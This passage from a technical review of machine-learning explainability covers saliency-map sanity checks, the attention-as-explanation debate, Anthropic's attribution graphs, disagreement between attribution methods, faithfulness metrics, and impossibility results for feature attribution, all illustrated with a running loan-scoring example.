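Treating explanations as statistics affects how a regulator would check whether a lender discriminates. Bordt and colleagues would have her measure fairness directly instead of inferring it from attributions. Reading the model may not answer the question either. Someone who reads a generalised additive model can see how each input changes the prediction, but not whether it would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use.

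They also expect most explanations, except counterfactuals, to be useful mainly to experts, since even scientists often misread *p*-values, which are simpler. This fits the loan case, where the applicant can understand a statement about her debt but would need training to interpret a table of Shapley values.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further and traces the field's failures to conceptual confusions and false assumptions that better implementation wouldn't fix. This seems too pessimistic, because counterfactuals answer a clear question, though a narrow one.

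### Looking for the computation

Mechanistic interpretability began partly as a reaction against heat maps. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that Chris Olah introduced the term in 2020 and later confirmed that he wanted to distinguish his work from saliency methods, which were attracting growing doubt. He and his colleagues compared their aim to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code.

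The loan model shows what they thought was missing. For the refused applicant, integrated gradients can't distinguish the original model from a purely additive one. A researcher who looked inside both models could find that only the original multiplies income by job security.

Researchers have found a mechanism in language models that continues repeated sequences. Given "ABABA", the model predicts "B". Some of its attention heads (separate units within an attention layer) locate an earlier "A", and others attend to the token after it. A heat map might highlight the right letters, but it wouldn't describe this procedure, which also applies to other repeated sequences. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that even this procedure covers only part of the path from input to output, since it leaves out how the model detects the repetition.

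Single neurons are often a poor place to look for such mechanisms. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that most neurons in a language model respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons that correspond to clearer concepts, which they call features. They found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When they amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

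Research on a network's internals can also produce explanations that are plausible but not faithful, as heat maps can. Freiesleben and König doubt that networks learn human concepts just by being trained on a task. They cite evidence that removing a neuron that seems to represent wings may barely change a bird classifier's predictions. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a similar problem with probes, which are small models trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activity. In badly designed experiments, probes appeared to find more information in random representations than in trained ones.

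The boundary between mechanistic interpretability and older methods was never very clear. In an influential 2022 guide, the researcher Neel Nanda avoided a strict definition of the field, saying it "feels distinct" and pointing to its culture and research taste. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some people now use the term "mechanistic interpretability" for any research on a model's internals, and that gradient-based attribution has returned as one of the field's tools. Heat-map methods had also drawn on the study of internals. Davies and Khakzar give the example of class activation mapping, the family that includes Grad-CAM.

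### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, combine the two approaches. Each graph explains a single prediction, a language model's output for one prompt, by tracing the steps inside the model as well as the influence of the input.

Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for "Dallas" activates one for "Texas", which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin". A saliency map could highlight "Dallas" and "capital" but not "Texas", which isn't in the question.

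To build a graph, the researchers first train a second network to imitate the layers that process each token separately, using features that are mostly inactive at any one time. They then run the prompt, add correction terms for the imitation's errors, and hold the model's attention weights fixed at their values for that prompt. This makes each feature's input a weighted sum of the activity of earlier features. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the slope of the second feature's input. This is gradient times input, applied between parts of the model. Finally, the researchers remove weak connections and group related features by hand.

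Fixing the attention weights simplifies the arithmetic but, as in layer-wise relevance propagation, leaves unexplained why the model attends where it does. The correction terms are also unexplained, and if they carry much of the influence, the graph leaves out much of the computation.

The researchers can check a graph by changing features in the original model. When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a convincing diagram, because the experiment could have contradicted what the graph implied.

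They reported that graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The figure depends on their judgement of what counts as satisfying. Amodei says that researchers have found only a small number of circuits so far, by hand, and that he expects a model to contain millions.

Bordt and colleagues think mechanistic methods should be judged, like other explanations, by which concrete questions they answer. The Dallas graph does well on this test because it shows whether the model went through an intermediate step. It would be less useful to someone refused a mortgage. Amodei cites mortgage assessment as a field where the law keeps out opaque models because decisions must be explainable, and he hopes interpretability will help in such cases. But a borrower would still need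 somebody to turn a graph of internal features into a reason she could check or dispute.

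## Do saliency maps depend on the model?

If an image network's weights are replaced with random numbers, it can no longer tell a dog from a bus, so an explanation of its output should change too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps do in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), and found that some popular methods gave nearly the same map for a trained network and a randomized one.

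### Scrambling the weights

If random numbers replace the loan model's coefficients, the explanation should change. Suppose the formula becomes −7·I + 4·I·J + 12·D. The refused applicant's gradient then changes from (30, 20, −15) to (−3, 4, 12). A method that merely listed the entries on her application would give the same list for both models, so nobody could learn anything about either model from it.

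Adebayo and colleagues worked mainly with Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting at the output and working back towards the pixels, and compared the map after each stage with the original. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others unchanged. They repeated the tests on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

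They compared the maps by eye and with four measures. Two were rank correlations, which measure how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance. One kept the signs of the attributions and the other ignored them. The other two measures came from image processing. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of two pictures, and the fourth measure compares the directions of their edges.

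| Method | Effect of randomising the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The map changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | The map stays almost the same | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The map stays almost the same | Fail |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The map looks similar, but its signs are scrambled | Mixed |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map to get finer detail, so it probably inherits guided backpropagation's insensitivity to the model's weights. In one example, guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and for one with completely random weights. Grad-CAM passed the test, but that result depends partly on how similarity is measured, since its SSIM scores were close to those of the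 two methods that failed.

The mixed results come from multiplying by the input. Black pixels stay blank whatever the model's weights are, so a white digit on a black background remains visible on the map. With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the bird in a photograph was still visible after several stages of randomisation, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

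Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. Compared with the maps from a network trained on the true labels, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed a lot, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, and the digit remained clearly visible in the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input.

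Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no model or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found a possible reason in a network with a single convolutional layer, where the slope at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nearby ReLUs are on. Across a uniform patch of sky, the ReLUs are all in the same state, so the slopes are equal. At an edge, some ReLUs switch state and the slopes change, even if the weights are random.

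### What a failure or a pass means

A failure shows that, for the images tested, the map doesn't depend on what the randomised layers had learned. So a developer can't use it to look for faults in those layers, and a doctor can't use it to check whether the network has learned anything about a disease. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that the map might still reflect the network's architecture. They present the tests as a step towards stricter evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods.

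Passing both tests shows only that a method's map changes when the weights do. A program that seeded a random-number generator with the weights and printed the resulting noise would also pass, even though its maps would be worthless. The tests can therefore rule a method out for some purposes, but they can't establish that its maps are faithful.

### Objections to the tests

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the developers of integrated gradients, replied in 2018 that their method passes if the test keeps the signs of the attributions. The defence is reasonable, because the sign separates evidence for a label from evidence against it. But it doesn't help someone looking at a map that shows only the size of each attribution.

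In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of task could have caused some of the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a random network's output may also depend on it, and a map that highlights the digit could be correct for both the trained and the random network. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single object in the centre.

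They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on only part of the picture. In one task, they paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from a particular group of categories, which included espresso but not baboon. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one. In another task, a network learned to recognise digits with the bottom half missing. Its guided-backpropagation maps for intact digits also differed clearly from those of a random network.

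Yona and Greenfeld show example pictures instead of measurements over many images, but a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation always ignores the weights. The method is still unsafe for ordinary photographs, where it can produce a convincing map of a network that has learned nothing. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should explain a model with a method whose output doesn't depend on that model. They worry that, with carefully chosen tasks, so many methods will pass the test that it won't help anyone choose between them.

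In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept the basic idea but object to ranking methods by how much their maps change. Several of them had helped develop LRP, which does badly in such rankings. When they blurred the parts of pictures that each method highlighted and measured how the model's output changed, LRP and guided backpropagation did better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

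They trace part of the conflict to the similarity measure. For each pair of patches, SSIM multiplies a term for average brightness by

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance between the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a constant. Unless the covariance is negative, this is smallest when the covariance is zero, as it is for two unrelated patches of noise. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so gradient maps score as very different partly because they are noisy. This may also be why Grad-CAM, whose maps are smooth, got high SSIM scores.

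Randomising from the top also leaves some of the network's behaviour intact. Binder and colleagues write the network as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, still trained, and g is the upper layers, which are scrambled. If φ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it whatever g is, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after g is scrambled.

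Strongly active parts of the lower layers also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of channels is ten times as active as another group of the same size. Binder and colleagues prove a result implying that, if random weights give the stronger group a positive contribution, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer in such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet labels stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too.

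Binder and colleagues would therefore use the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all. That seems right, but their arguments are strongest when some trained layers remain. They are a weaker defence of guided backpropagation on Inception v3, because its maps still looked the same after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer.

Gupta and Arora responded by modifying gradient times input so that it would pass. They noticed that a network's maps for a picture of a 3 all showed the 3, even when the map was supposed to explain the label "5" or "7". Their version keeps a pixel's positive score only if it is higher for the chosen label than for any other, and a negative score only if it is lower. It blanks all other pixels.

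With random weights, each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels is equally likely to win a pixel, so only one or two pixels in every thousand should survive. In Gupta and Arora's example, a map of a bird went almost blank as soon as they randomised the output layer. But the rule for blanking pixels would cause this even if the surviving pixels explained a trained network no better than before. They call for tests that disrupt the network less.

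### The same output with a different map

A map can also change when the model's output doesn't. Suppose the lender starts recording debt as the amount above 1, so the refused applicant's debt of 1 is entered as 0. The lender adjusts the formula to 10·I + 20·I·J − 15·(D + 1), and every applicant gets the same score as before. But gradient times input now assigns 0 to her debt instead of −15.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, did the same thing with handwritten digits. One network took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other took values from −1 to 0, with its first-layer biases adjusted so that the outputs were identical. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave the same maps for both networks because the slopes hadn't changed. Gradient times input and LRP gave different maps. Integrated gradients gave the same maps when the reference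 was a black picture but different maps when it was zero, because zero is black in the first encoding and white in the second. When the shift was a chequered pattern instead of a constant, the integrated gradients maps differed with the black reference too.

Kindermans and colleagues conclude that these methods are unreliable. For integrated gradients, it seems more accurate to say that the reference has changed. A debt of 0 in the lender's new records means a debt of 1 in the old ones, so the two explanations compare the applicant with different people. If the lender converts the reference along with the data, debt gets −15 again. This is a practical danger because people often shift data before training, and someone reading the explanation may not know what zero stands for. Kindermans and colleagues also warn that a model's owner can deliberately make its explanations look harmless without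 changing its predictions.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed the pictures themselves, by too little for a person to notice. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly. After random noise was added, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average for the gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, though the maps kept their overall shape. Changes designed to disturb a map altered it much more and could move it to a different part of the picture, while the label stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to disturb.

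Example-based explanations were fragile too. After a small change to a picture, on average only two of the five training images that had most influenced the prediction stayed in the top five.

Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the change in the maps more to the network than to the methods. A gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original picture and the altered one, and that sensitivity differs between the two. The maps can therefore be faithful to the network and still be of little use. A doctor who uses a heat map to choose where to take a biopsy assumes that the map for a nearly identical scan would highlight the same place.

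Methods that don't use gradients have a similar problem. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, a 2018 paper, added slight noise to handwritten digits. The predicted probabilities barely changed, but the explanations from LIME and occlusion changed dramatically in some cases. LIME was the most sensitive because it highlights a few large patches. LIME itself probably causes some of the change, since a small difference in its fit can replace one whole patch with another.

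### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights are part of the model's own computation, so they depend on the model. Researchers dispute how much the output depends on them. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied BiLSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions, and then used an attention layer to average the results. They reasoned that if the weights explain the output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the output.

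Ranking words by attention weight and by gradient gave orders that agreed only weakly. For film reviews, the rank correlation averaged 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order. For newsgroup posts it was about 0.1. Changing the attention weights also often made little difference to the network's output. For example, the network gave one negative review a score of 0.01 and attended strongly to the word "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that favoured "was" and produced the same score.

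They got much better agreement, about 0.65 for film reviews, from a simpler network that processes each word separately. This suggests that the BiLSTM results were poor because each word's vector also carries information about its neighbours. The vector for "was", for example, may contain much of the information from "waste".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but not the experiments with altered weights. They objected that the new weights were chosen separately for each text, and argued that an explanation needn't be the only possible one. Some of the tasks also hardly needed attention. On the newsgroup posts, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) only from 0.942 to 0.934.

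They also compared the original weights with alternative ones from a model trained to make the same predictions while attending differently. They gave each set of weights to a simpler model that saw one word at a time. In diagnosing diabetes from hospital notes, the simpler model scored 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with the alternative ones and 0.40 with equal weights. The alternative weights were also worse than the original ones for two of the other three tasks, and as good for the third.

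This shows the original weights weren't arbitrary, but it is weak evidence that they explain the original model, because a word can help a second model even if the first hardly relied on it. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say the weights capture a kind of word importance that isn't specific to one model.

Chaszczewicz cites later work in which a range of attribution methods agreed little with one another, so attention's weak correlation with gradients doesn't prove that attention is at fault. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that people should use saliency methods to find out which words mattered, since researchers designed those methods to do that.

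### What carries over to transformers

The experiments on saliency maps described above used convolutional and fully connected networks, so their results may not hold for transformers. Guided backpropagation, which did worst, is defined for ReLUs, and many transformers use smoother activation functions. The effect of shifting the input follows from algebra, so it applies to any network whose first layer can absorb the shift. Binder and colleagues' point about skip connections is especially relevant to transformers, which have them around every attention layer. Any nonlinear network could have fragile gradients, but the degree of fragility has to be measured for each network.

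Recent work on transformers supports Jain and Wallace's narrower claim that raw attention weights are a poor guide to what an output depends on. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains that an attention layer averages vectors, so moving an amount δ of weight from the second token to the first changes the layer's output by δ·(v₁ − v₂), where v₁ and v₂ are the tokens' vectors. If the vectors are the same, the output doesn't change.

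To compare several ways of scoring tokens, *Contribution Weights* (2026) removed tokens and observed how the output changed. Raw attention weights did worst in every task. Multiplying each weight by the length of the token's vector helped, and taking the vector's direction into account helped most. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the attention heads with the highest average weights weren't necessarily the most important to performance.

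Attention weights are also harder to interpret in later layers, because information from different tokens mixes as it passes through the network, and a late weight no longer refers to a single input word. Attention rollout tries to correct for this by multiplying the layers' attention matrices together. The version that Sarpong and Commey describe first averages each matrix with the identity matrix, which assumes that half of every token's information skips the attention layer, whatever the network actually does. According to *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), people still widely use attention weights for debugging despite the doubts about them.

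Attention weights may be more faithful in some models. *CVTA* (2026) introduces a model that forecasts irregular time series and tests its attention weights by setting some of them to zero. Removing the three variables with the least attention had almost no effect on the error, and the paper concludes that the weights are faithful. But the test averages over many forecasts, so it is better evidence about which variables matter in general than about why the model made any one forecast.

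## What can an attribution tell you about a model's behaviour?

Methods that pass the randomisation tests can still give different attributions for the same prediction, so passing isn't enough to decide which method to use. For the refused applicant, the gradient is (30, 20, −15), while integrated gradients gives (20, 10, −15). Both rank income first, but the gradient ranks job security second and integrated gradients ranks debt second, so which two features she is told mattered most depends on the method.

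### How much the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all knew that the raw numbers from different methods aren't comparable, but most expected the methods to agree on the top features and on whether each counted for or against the output. One data scientist had seen two explanations of a refused loan disagree on whether a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

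Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. The applicant's two explanations have a feature agreement of ½ when k = 2, because only income is in the top two of both. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists.

They then compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients. For a network that predicted COMPAS risk levels from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for a classifier of news stories, where most pairs of methods agreed on the positions of fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For photographs, disagreement depended on the size of the features. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked large patches similarly,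 with a correlation of 0.90, but the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement is to be expected because the methods measure different things. The gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while gradient times input and integrated gradients measure contributions. On the COMPAS data, the methods within each pair agreed well, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

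How people chose between conflicting explanations is more worrying. In an online study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time, against 7.0% for gradient times input. Common reasons were that a method had better theory behind it or was more recent, that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, and that an explanation matched the participant's intuition, which is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two proposed measuring faithfulness. The sample is small, but it suggests that practitioners had no agreed procedure.

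*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. This could spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

### Measuring faithfulness

The most common way to measure faithfulness is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and see how fast the output falls. If f₀ is the original output and fₖ is the output after k deletions, the score after L deletions is

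deletion score = [ (f₀ − f₁) + (f₀ − f₂) + … + (f₀ − f_L) ] / (L + 1)

A high score means the output fell quickly. You can also delete the lowest-ranked features first, in which case the output should fall slowly, or start from a blank picture and insert the highest-ranked features first.

In all of these procedures, the output may fall only because the network has never seen a picture with holes in it, a problem that Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out. Nobody knows in advance which kind of replacement avoids this.

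Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, showed that the ranking of saliency methods can depend on how the test deletes pixels. They took a network that classified small colour pictures with 86% accuracy and scored four saliency methods and an edge detector that ignored the network. Gradient times input scored best when they replaced deleted pixels with the average colour, but SHAP scored best when they used random colours. Deleting the lowest-ranked pixels first reversed much of the order, and the edge detector was then among the best.

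The edge detector did well because it ranks large patches of uniform colour low. Painting over such a patch with the average colour removes little that the network could use, so the output hardly changes. The edge detector therefore got a good deletion score even though its map couldn't explain the network.

The rankings also varied from picture to picture. Tomsett and colleagues measured their consistency with a statistic that is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on every picture and 0 if the order is random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable, and the highest value in the study was 0.48. So the method with the best average score may still give a poor map for a particular picture.

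Tomsett and colleagues also tried a measure that deletes one pixel at a time and correlates each pixel's attribution with the change in output. If this measured the same thing as the deletion score, pictures whose maps scored well on one should have scored well on the other. For the four saliency methods, the correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. Tomsett and colleagues used only one network and say that their results don't generalise, but the results are enough to show that a single faithfulness score can mislead. So Binder and colleagues' finding that LRP does well when the highlighted regions are blurred may depend partly on the choice of blurring.

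Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019 to avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The researcher computes a map for every training picture, removes the highest-ranked pixels and trains a new network on the altered pictures. If the attribution method found the pixels that matter, the new network should be much less accurate. Removing any pixels may reduce accuracy, so the researcher compares the new network with one trained after removing randomly chosen pixels. If the new network is no less accurate than that one, the attribution method did no better than chance at finding important pixels.

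Because the new network is trained on pictures with holes, the holes no longer disrupt its predictions, but it is a different network from the one being explained. Suppose postcode always predicts income, and a lender's model uses only income. If a researcher removes income and retrains, the new model can use postcode instead and be just as accurate, even though the attribution to income was right. ROAR also requires a lot of computation, and it can only score a method as a whole, not an individual explanation.

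Researchers can also build a task in which they know what the model should use, as Shrikumar and colleagues did with DNA patterns. They then have a correct answer to compare the attribution with, provided that the model learned to use what they planted. But success on an artificial task may not carry over. Tomsett and colleagues tried this approach with pictures generated from rules and could get correct maps only for very simple models. The results didn't match what they later saw on more complex models.

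### Attribution and the effect of a change

People often want an attribution to answer a more specific question, such as whether paying off some debt would raise the applicant's score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods can't reliably answer such questions for complex models. The class contains every method that is linear and satisfies completeness, measured against the average output if there are several reference inputs. If a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature an attribution that depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both linear and satisfy completeness.

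The loan model shows why this is a problem. Suppose four lenders treat income and job security as before but treat debt differently. The reference applicant has no debt, and the actual applicant has a debt of 1.

| Lender | How the score changes as debt rises from 0 | Attribution to debt | Effect of raising debt from 1 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | Falls by 15 per unit | −15 | −1.5 |
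| B | Falls by 20 until debt is 0.8, then rises by 25 per unit | −15 | +2.5 |
| C | Falls by 15 until debt is 0.5, then stays level | −15 | 0 |
| D | Rises by 1.5 until debt is 0.9, then falls by 15 per unit | 0 | −1.5 |

SHAP and integrated gradients give the applicant's debt the same attribution at lenders A, B and C, but paying off a tenth of that debt would raise her score at A, lower it at B and leave it unchanged at C. At lender D, her debt gets an attribution of zero, although a small change in it would have exactly the same effect as at A.

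The theorem generalises this example. Suppose an auditor wants to know which of two ways a model responds to one feature near a given input, such as rising or falling. She sees the attributions and applies any rule she likes to choose an answer. Let her specificity be the chance that she correctly recognises the first kind of response, and her sensitivity the chance that she correctly recognises the second, each for the model on which her rule does worst. Then

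specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

She could get a total of exactly 1 by tossing a coin and ignoring the attributions.

The proof uses the same reasoning as the table. For any response near the input and any attribution value for the feature, there is a model with both. To build it, one keeps the model fixed near the input and changes its outputs elsewhere until the average over the reference inputs gives the chosen attribution.

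This requires two conditions:

- Some of the reference inputs must have values of the feature outside the range of changes that the auditor is asking about. In the table, she asks about debts between 0.9 and 1.1, and the reference is 0.
- The set of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that bend in this way. ReLU networks of moderate size are, but linear models aren't.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions usually mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore considered a family of very simple models with one feature, which includes f(x) = x² − x. At x = 1 the slope is +1, so a small increase in x raises the output. Suppose the reference inputs have an average of 0 and their squares have an average of 0.6. The average output is 0.6 and the output at x = 1 is 0, so the attribution is −0.6. Anyone who read the minus sign as "raising x lowers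 the output" would be wrong. When Bilodeau and colleagues replaced x² with ax² and drew a from a normal distribution centred on 0, the sign was wrong more than a quarter of the time.

They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image data sets, training ten networks on each. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and used attributions to predict whether increasing it would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data sets. On images, every method was close to guessing.

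The experiment on direction is a harsher test than it looks, because it treats a larger attribution as a sign that increasing the feature raises the output. Suppose an applicant with half the usual income, good job security and a debt of 1 is compared with the typical approved applicant. Her income gets an attribution of −15 because it is below the reference, although raising it would help her. A careful reader would allow for this by checking whether her income is above or below the reference. This problem may partly explain why integrated gradients generally did better when the reference was each feature's minimum value, since nobody is then below it. But Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that reads attributions without such a check, and the theorem covers every rule for reading them, including careful ones.

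The gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether a smooth model is sensitive to a feature if the changes to that feature are small enough. It can fail for larger changes. At lender B, the gradient correctly shows that paying off a tenth of the debt would lower the score, but it doesn't show that paying off all of it would raise the score by 15.

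Their recommendation is to change the feature and run the model. To find out whether debt affects the score at all, an auditor can try n random values of debt within a range of width δ and see if the score ever moves. If it can't change by more than L per unit of debt, and somewhere in the range it moves by at least ε, her chance of noticing is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If L = 50, δ = 1 and ε = 1, a hundred runs give her about a 98% chance. If debt has no effect, she will never wrongly conclude that it does.

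When features may matter in combination, the number of runs the method needs grows exponentially with the number of features. In one of the paper's examples, testing ten pixels where a watermark might appear takes roughly 20,000 runs. But for a question about one feature, anyone with access to the model seems to have little reason to infer the answer from an attribution instead of testing the feature directly.

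### Contributions and predictions

Defenders of attribution can reply that these methods were never meant to predict the effect of a change. In their survey, Sarpong and Commey distinguish attribution from the causal effect of changing a feature, and say that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a reference. They think the question of which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, because each is correct given its own assumptions.

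This is a good answer to the claim that the numbers are false. The attribution of −15 correctly describes lenders A, B and C, because at all three the applicant would gain 15 points if she had no debt. But the theorem's first condition limits this answer. If the reference is the change she is considering, and debt is the only feature that differs, completeness makes the attribution exactly right, but the attribution is then just the difference between two runs of the model.

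The reply doesn't help people who read attributions as predictions, and many do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on overall survival. The example of Lender D shows why that doesn't follow. The data scientists in Krishna and colleagues' study also expected attributions to reveal which features matter, and didn't mention a reference. Stating the reference is therefore not enough, because readers also need to know that small changes may have quite different effects.

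### When an explanation narrows down the model

An auditor may want to use explanations to learn how the model treats other people, not just to predict one change. For this she needs explanations that are informative in Günther and colleagues' sense, meaning that they make the set of possible models less complex.

They measure complexity by how well a set of models can fit random labels. Draw n inputs at random, give each a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and find the model in the set whose outputs match the labels best. The average quality of this match is the set's Rademacher complexity:

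R(F) = average of [ max over g in F of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ · g(xᵢ) ]

An explanation is informative if this number is lower for models that give the same output and explanation than for all models that give the same output. If it isn't lower, models that match on both can still behave in almost any way on new inputs.

The definition excludes some explanations that are perfectly faithful but useless, such as one that repeats the output. It also excludes a plausible story a lender makes up without looking at the model, since the same story would fit every model.

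Whether an explanation is informative depends on what the auditor already knows about the model:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | Linear, or a function whose slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor that allows exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
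| Counterfactual | Any differentiable function | A function whose slopes are limited |

Even when a model looks simple, its gradient for one applicant can be a poor guide to how it treats others. Suppose debt, D, contributes −15·D + 0.01·sin(10,000·D) to the score. This is never more than 0.01 points from the original −15·D, but its slope varies between −115 and +85. A gradient explanation would correctly report the slope at the applicant's exact debt, but an auditor would learn almost nothing from it about anyone else.

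SHAP with marginal sampling has a different weakness, because it runs the model on applicants who don't exist. When every past applicant had either both income and job security or neither, the refused applicant's attributions were 10 for income and 5 for job security. If the lender then subtracts 20 points from anyone with an income but no job security, and adds 20 for anyone with job security but no income, no real applicant's score changes, but the attributions become 0 and 15. Günther and colleagues also use the possibility of changing a model only where there are no data to show that SHAP can be uninformative, even for simple models, if the data occupy only a small part of the possible inputs.

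They propose two ways to make explanations informative. A developer could disclose a property of the model, such as a limit on the depth of its trees or on how fast its output can change. Or the explanation could include the range over which it applies. For example, a locally stable gradient explanation comes with a radius r, a number δ and a guarantee that for any two inputs within r of the applicant, the gradients differ by at most δ times the distance between the inputs. For the rippled score, δ would have to be about a million for any useful radius, so the auditor would know not to generalise.

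Günther and colleagues conclude that, without such additions, local explanations of complex models are "meaningless". That goes too far for the person affected. If the lender truthfully tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with a third less debt, she has learned what she wanted to know. The statement counts as uninformative because it gives the model's output at just one more point, and a random sample would almost never include that point. The result is therefore a strong objection to drawing conclusions about other applicants from a single explanation, but a weak objection to using one to answer a question about her own case.

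### Checking explanations from the outside

An auditor might hope to make up for uninformative explanations by collecting many of them, and could check whether each is true by comparing it with the decisions on similar applicants. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) analyses an auditor who sees only a list of decisions and an explanation for each. In the paper's framework, every explanation includes a simple local model and the region where it is supposed to match the real model. The auditor wants to estimate how often the local models fail to match the real one in their regions.

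Someone testing an explanation needs other decisions from inside the region it covers. The smaller the region, the more decisions she must collect. Suppose a region contains one applicant in a million. With 10,000 other decisions, she has only about a 1% chance of finding even one in that region, so she usually couldn't tell a false explanation from a true one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that auditing is possible when regions are reasonably large, but they find that regions are often too small in practice. The problem is worst when models use many features, because few inputs are then close to one another.

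The difficulty is that the auditor cannot run the model herself. If she could, she could make up applicants inside the region and test the explanation on them directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Even then, a good match would show only that the explanation was accurate within its region, and the lender could still mislead the applicant in some other way.

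## Do explanations help the people who use a model's output?

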